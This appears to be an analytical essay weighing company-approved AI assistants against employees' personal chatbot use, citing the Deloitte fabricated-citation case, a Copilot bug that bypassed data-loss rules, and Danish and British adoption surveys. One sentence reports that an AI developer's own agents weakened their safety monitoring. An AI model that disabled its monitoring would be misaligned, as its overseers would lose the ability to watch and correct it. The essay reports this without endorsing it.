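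The final report was dated July 4. On August 22, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about errors that a welfare academic had noticed. The report attributed two nonexistent books to Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written blog posts with similar titles, and cited one on five pages and the other on a sixth. A journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a principle of software design, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare payments.

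Deloitte confirmed that AI had caused the citation errors, and its own review then found more, including in the summary of the court case. On September 8, the department asked Deloitte to return the final installment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte delivered a corrected report on September 26 and said the findings had not changed. The department also kept the recommendations, Accounting Times reports. The recommendations may be sound, but readers need real references to see why.

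The case is hard to classify as sanctioned or unsanctioned. Deloitte had approved MyAssist, but the department had not agreed to the use of AI for citations, and Deloitte acknowledged that its team had broken the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte didn't specify which version of ChatGPT the team had used or which of the two tools generated the references to nonexistent books. The tool on the department's system was for analyzing code, so the case doesn't show that a tool hosted by the department generated the false references.

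Deloitte had many parts of a governed deployment in place. MyAssist ran in a private cloud, which protected the data but didn't make its output more accurate. Everyone on the team had learned to check AI output against the sources. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Anyone who looked up the two books in a library catalog would have caught the missed errors, so checking failed on an easy case. Approval also didn't guarantee a recent model. MyAssist still used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in 2023, alongside the newer GPT-4o.

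Only eleven days after the journalist's question, Deloitte could name the tools, the two tasks and what the team had typed in, though it's unclear from its letter whether it learned this from logs or from asking people. But even good records help the people who rely on a firm's work only if the firm shares them. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the client department of the cause, but the client replied that nobody had ever mentioned AI. Deloitte's list of changes to the corrected report included a note on the code analysis tool but nothing on the tools used for the citations.

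### Does approval make people check less?

Employees might reasonably assume that an approved tool has been tested, and so check its answers less carefully. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Matthew Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, described in Fortune (2026). They gave more than 1,200 human-resources and finance professionals the same document containing several errors. Some participants were told that a human employee had written it, others that an AI tool had, and others that a named "AI employee" had. Those who thought the AI employee had written it found fewer errors and felt less accountable for them.

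The experiment suggests that people check less when AI has an official place in the organization. But a named AI employee has a job as well as the company's approval, while most approved assistants are just features in software like Word. The experiment also didn't compare an approved tool with an unapproved one. A direct test would give reviewers the same draft, telling half that it came from the company's assistant and the other half that it came from a colleague's private ChatGPT account.

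The British pilot suggests that approval affects people differently. Interviewees trusted the department to deal with Copilot's security risks, and some hadn't read the security guidance or thought it didn't apply to them. Others were so unsure of the rules that they used Copilot less than they could have. One worried "that the information might be sensitive". This evidence is mostly about data security, and people who trust a tool with their files may still doubt its answers, as interviewees generally did. They said they regularly checked Copilot's answers.

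Even a small drop in checking could cancel out the benefit of a better tool. Suppose the approved assistant is wrong 4% of the time and a personal one 5%, because the approved assistant has access to the right documents. If users catch 50% of the approved assistant's errors but 60% of the personal one's, they miss errors in 2% of the answers from each. These figures are invented, but they suggest that employers should measure both the approved assistant's accuracy and how well staff check its answers.

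### When everyone shares a weak point

A company that relies on one assistant also relies on its supplier's security. On January 21, 2026, Microsoft identified a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the chat assistant in its office software. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the assistant was summarizing emails labeled confidential, even where the organization had data loss prevention rules to stop it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the flaw affected emails in the Sent and Drafts folders, which can also contain text from incoming messages. Microsoft has released a fix.

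The harm seems to have been limited. Microsoft denied that any data had leaked to outside users. According to TahawulTech, the National Health Service in England, which had shown staff a notice about the flaw, told the BBC that the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) goes further than either account and refers to privacy breaches. An employee who pastes the same email into a personal account exposes it more, because another company then holds a copy under its own terms.

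However, organizations that had set up their rules correctly still lost the protection, and their employees could not have prevented it. A careful employee can decide not to paste a confidential email into ChatGPT, but can't easily stop a built-in assistant from reading the Sent folder.

A built-in assistant can also expose old mistakes in a company's access settings. Copilot searches whatever its user has permission to open, including files the user should never have had access to. An employee who would not have found a salary list in a forgotten folder might now get it in answer to an ordinary question. A personal chatbot can't do this unless the employee gives it the file. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the report on a larger British trial, warns that the assistant's searches may reveal such problems. Organizations can correct the permissions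 before a roll-out, but the purchase price doesn't cover that work.

Central records can fail as well. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* notes that Copilot had already drawn criticism the previous September over a glitch that allowed false audit logs. An investigator who trusts a false log may be worse off than one who knows there is no record. An approved agent may also weaken the controls meant to monitor it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that its own agents had weakened safety monitoring.

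### The trade between recall and variety

A single approved assistant can repeat one mistake across the company, but its logs can help the company find and correct that mistake. Suppose a fault in the approved assistant spoils 1,000 documents. If staff had split the work evenly between it and two other assistants, each with a 50% chance of sharing the fault, about 667 documents would be wrong on average. With the single assistant, 200 documents remain wrong if the logs let the company correct 80% of the 1,000. With three assistants, 600 remain wrong if the company has to rely on what staff remember and can correct only 10% of the 667.

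In this example, the single assistant does better as long as the company finds at least 40% of the faulty documents through the logs. Variety would have to help much more than it does here to change the result, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

The result changes if the mistake does its damage before anyone can correct it. Someone can correct a wrong summary later, but a company may never recover a mistaken payment, and a wrong safety limit may injure someone the same day. Logs help little in these cases, so someone has to check the answer before anyone acts on it. Staff who use other assistants may not notice the mistake, because they may never work on the same case.

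The trade also assumes that the logs are complete and that someone finds the fault, which is harder when all staff get the same wrong answer. The company could reduce this problem by putting a small random sample of questions to a second model and investigating the cases where the answers differ. The two models will share some errors, but the company would find some faults while the logs still exist.

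### Uses that planners miss

The best argument for letting employees choose their own tools is that they know their work better than the people who plan an official roll-out. A claims handler may notice that an assistant is good at turning a surveyor's notes into a list of questions, a use that a project team might not think to test. The handler can try such a use in a minute and stop if it doesn't help.

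MIT's Project NANDA found personal chatbot accounts at more than 90% of companies. Its report argues that employees' own tools often give a better return than official projects (Lichtenberg, 2025, *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*). The researchers attribute this to employees' tools being flexible and fitting into their daily work, while official projects stall in the pilot stage. They found that only 5% of organizations had seen transformative returns from AI.

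The study's comparison of official AI projects with employees' private use is not entirely fair, because it judges them by different standards. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They counted official projects as successful only if they affected the company's profits, whereas private use can seem successful just by saving an employee time. That time may never show up in the company's accounts, and neither will the costs of an error or a leak that nobody traces to the tool. The study is therefore stronger evidence that official projects disappoint than that private use benefits the company.

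*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares two European surveys from 2024, one of workers and one of companies. In a small number of cases, many workers reported using generative AI while few companies reported adopting AI, which would fit with staff starting to use it on their own. In other cases, companies reported more AI use than their workers did, probably because the AI ran in the background. The surveys also had different respondents and questions, so the gaps can't show how much employee-led use there was.

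### The Danish survey

The best test of what employers add comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful, such as accounting, office work and teaching. The researchers invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and compared workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation.

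| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The 41% supports the case for bottom-up use, because these people had started without encouragement, a tool or training from their employer. It doesn't measure unsanctioned use, since some of their employers may have allowed chatbots without promoting them. Only about 6% of employers in the survey explicitly prohibited chatbots.

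But the other rows suggest that employees find more uses with their employer's support. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with roughly 17% where employers had taken some initiative. Take-up also differed, so among all workers the figures are about 3 in 100 and between 10 and 16 in 100. Some of the new tasks used AI, such as drafting marketing copy, and others were created by it, such as checking its output. About 35% of the new AI-related work was quality review, ethics or compliance.

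Of the three measures, encouragement made the biggest difference on its own, and it costs almost nothing. Users whose employers encouraged them also reported saving more time and producing better work. Company chatbots and training without encouragement were associated with smaller reported benefits, perhaps because these employers mainly wanted to prevent misuse, as Humlum and Vestergaard suggest. An employer that buys an assistant but mostly warns staff about it may therefore pay for it without getting most of the benefits.

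The survey can't prove that encouragement caused the difference. An employer may encourage chatbots because its staff have already found good uses for them, though this worry is somewhat reduced because the results hold for firms of similar age, size and productivity. The survey didn't measure errors or data leaks, so encouragement could have increased mistakes as well as use. Workers also estimated the benefits themselves, and the study found no effect larger than 2% on earnings or working hours, even at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and invested in them.

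When an employee hides a useful discovery, colleagues can't benefit from it. If one claims handler finds a way to save an hour a day and tells nobody, 59 others in the department keep doing the job the slow way. An approved assistant makes it safer to share the discovery, though employees may still keep quiet if they expect more work in return. Central approval is therefore compatible with employee-led discovery, as long as the company approves an account for broad use and lets staff decide what to try within its rules on data and decisions.

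### What official roll-outs achieved

The larger British trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations from September 30 to December 31, 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which the Government Digital Service says would come to 13 working days a year. Most users (82%) didn't want to go back to working without it.

The estimate is probably too high. The 7,115 participants who answered the survey, just over a third of license holders, chose from ranges such as "more than an hour". Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, while the software's records showed about 20% of license holders inactive in a given month. These measures aren't identical, but they suggest that keen users were more likely to respond. If everyone who didn't respond had saved no time, the average would fall to about nine minutes.

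The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but measured time differently. Its staff recorded individual tasks, and the evaluators counted the time as a loss if the user discarded the output or did the task only because Copilot was available. They still found small time savings on most kinds of task, but no good evidence that these made anyone more productive. Colleagues without a license hadn't noticed any improvement either. The department says it collected little data on productivity, so these findings are only weak evidence that Copilot had no effect on it.

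Slow approval still wastes time if the savings are real. Even at nine minutes a day, a six-month delay for 1,000 employees would lose about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten people's work for a year. Employees who use personal accounts in the meantime recover some of that time, but they expose the company to risks it hasn't assessed. This is a good reason to approve a general assistant quickly for low-risk work.

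Employers also shouldn't judge an official roll-out by how often people use the tool. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a company that set monthly targets for use of its AI platform. The researchers had the text and time of every query from about 5,000 employees in 42 branches between March and December 2025. Repeated queries clustered near the monthly deadline and fell when the company lowered the target, although the tool hadn't changed. Some staff were apparently asking questions just to meet the target. Unsanctioned use is a more reliable sign of demand because employees aren't doing it to satisfy management.

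Logs can still help an employer learn which uses have caught on if it looks at tasks instead of totals. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) did this across companies in *How Organizations Use AI* by linking ChatGPT Enterprise records to workers' roles and sorting their messages by task. Their data for the sixth month after adoption covers more than 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. They found that firms differed widely in how quickly, how broadly and for what purposes they used the product, and concluded that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. An employer can study its own records in the same way, but not those of personal accounts.

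### When both arrangements exist at once

Most employers that deploy an AI assistant will still have unsanctioned use. In early 2026, the research company Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. Among employees with access to company AI tools, 88% also used personal ones for work, according to Dynamic Business. People said they used the personal tools mainly to save time.

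Netskope's 2026 figures suggest a much lower share. About a fifth of the people who used company AI accounts also used personal ones. The gap may come partly from phone use, which Netskope's records can easily miss, and partly from employees who have used a personal tool once or twice. Some of the 88% may also have had permission.

A company's logs become less useful as employees do more of their work in personal tools, while a flaw in the approved assistant can still affect most of the staff.
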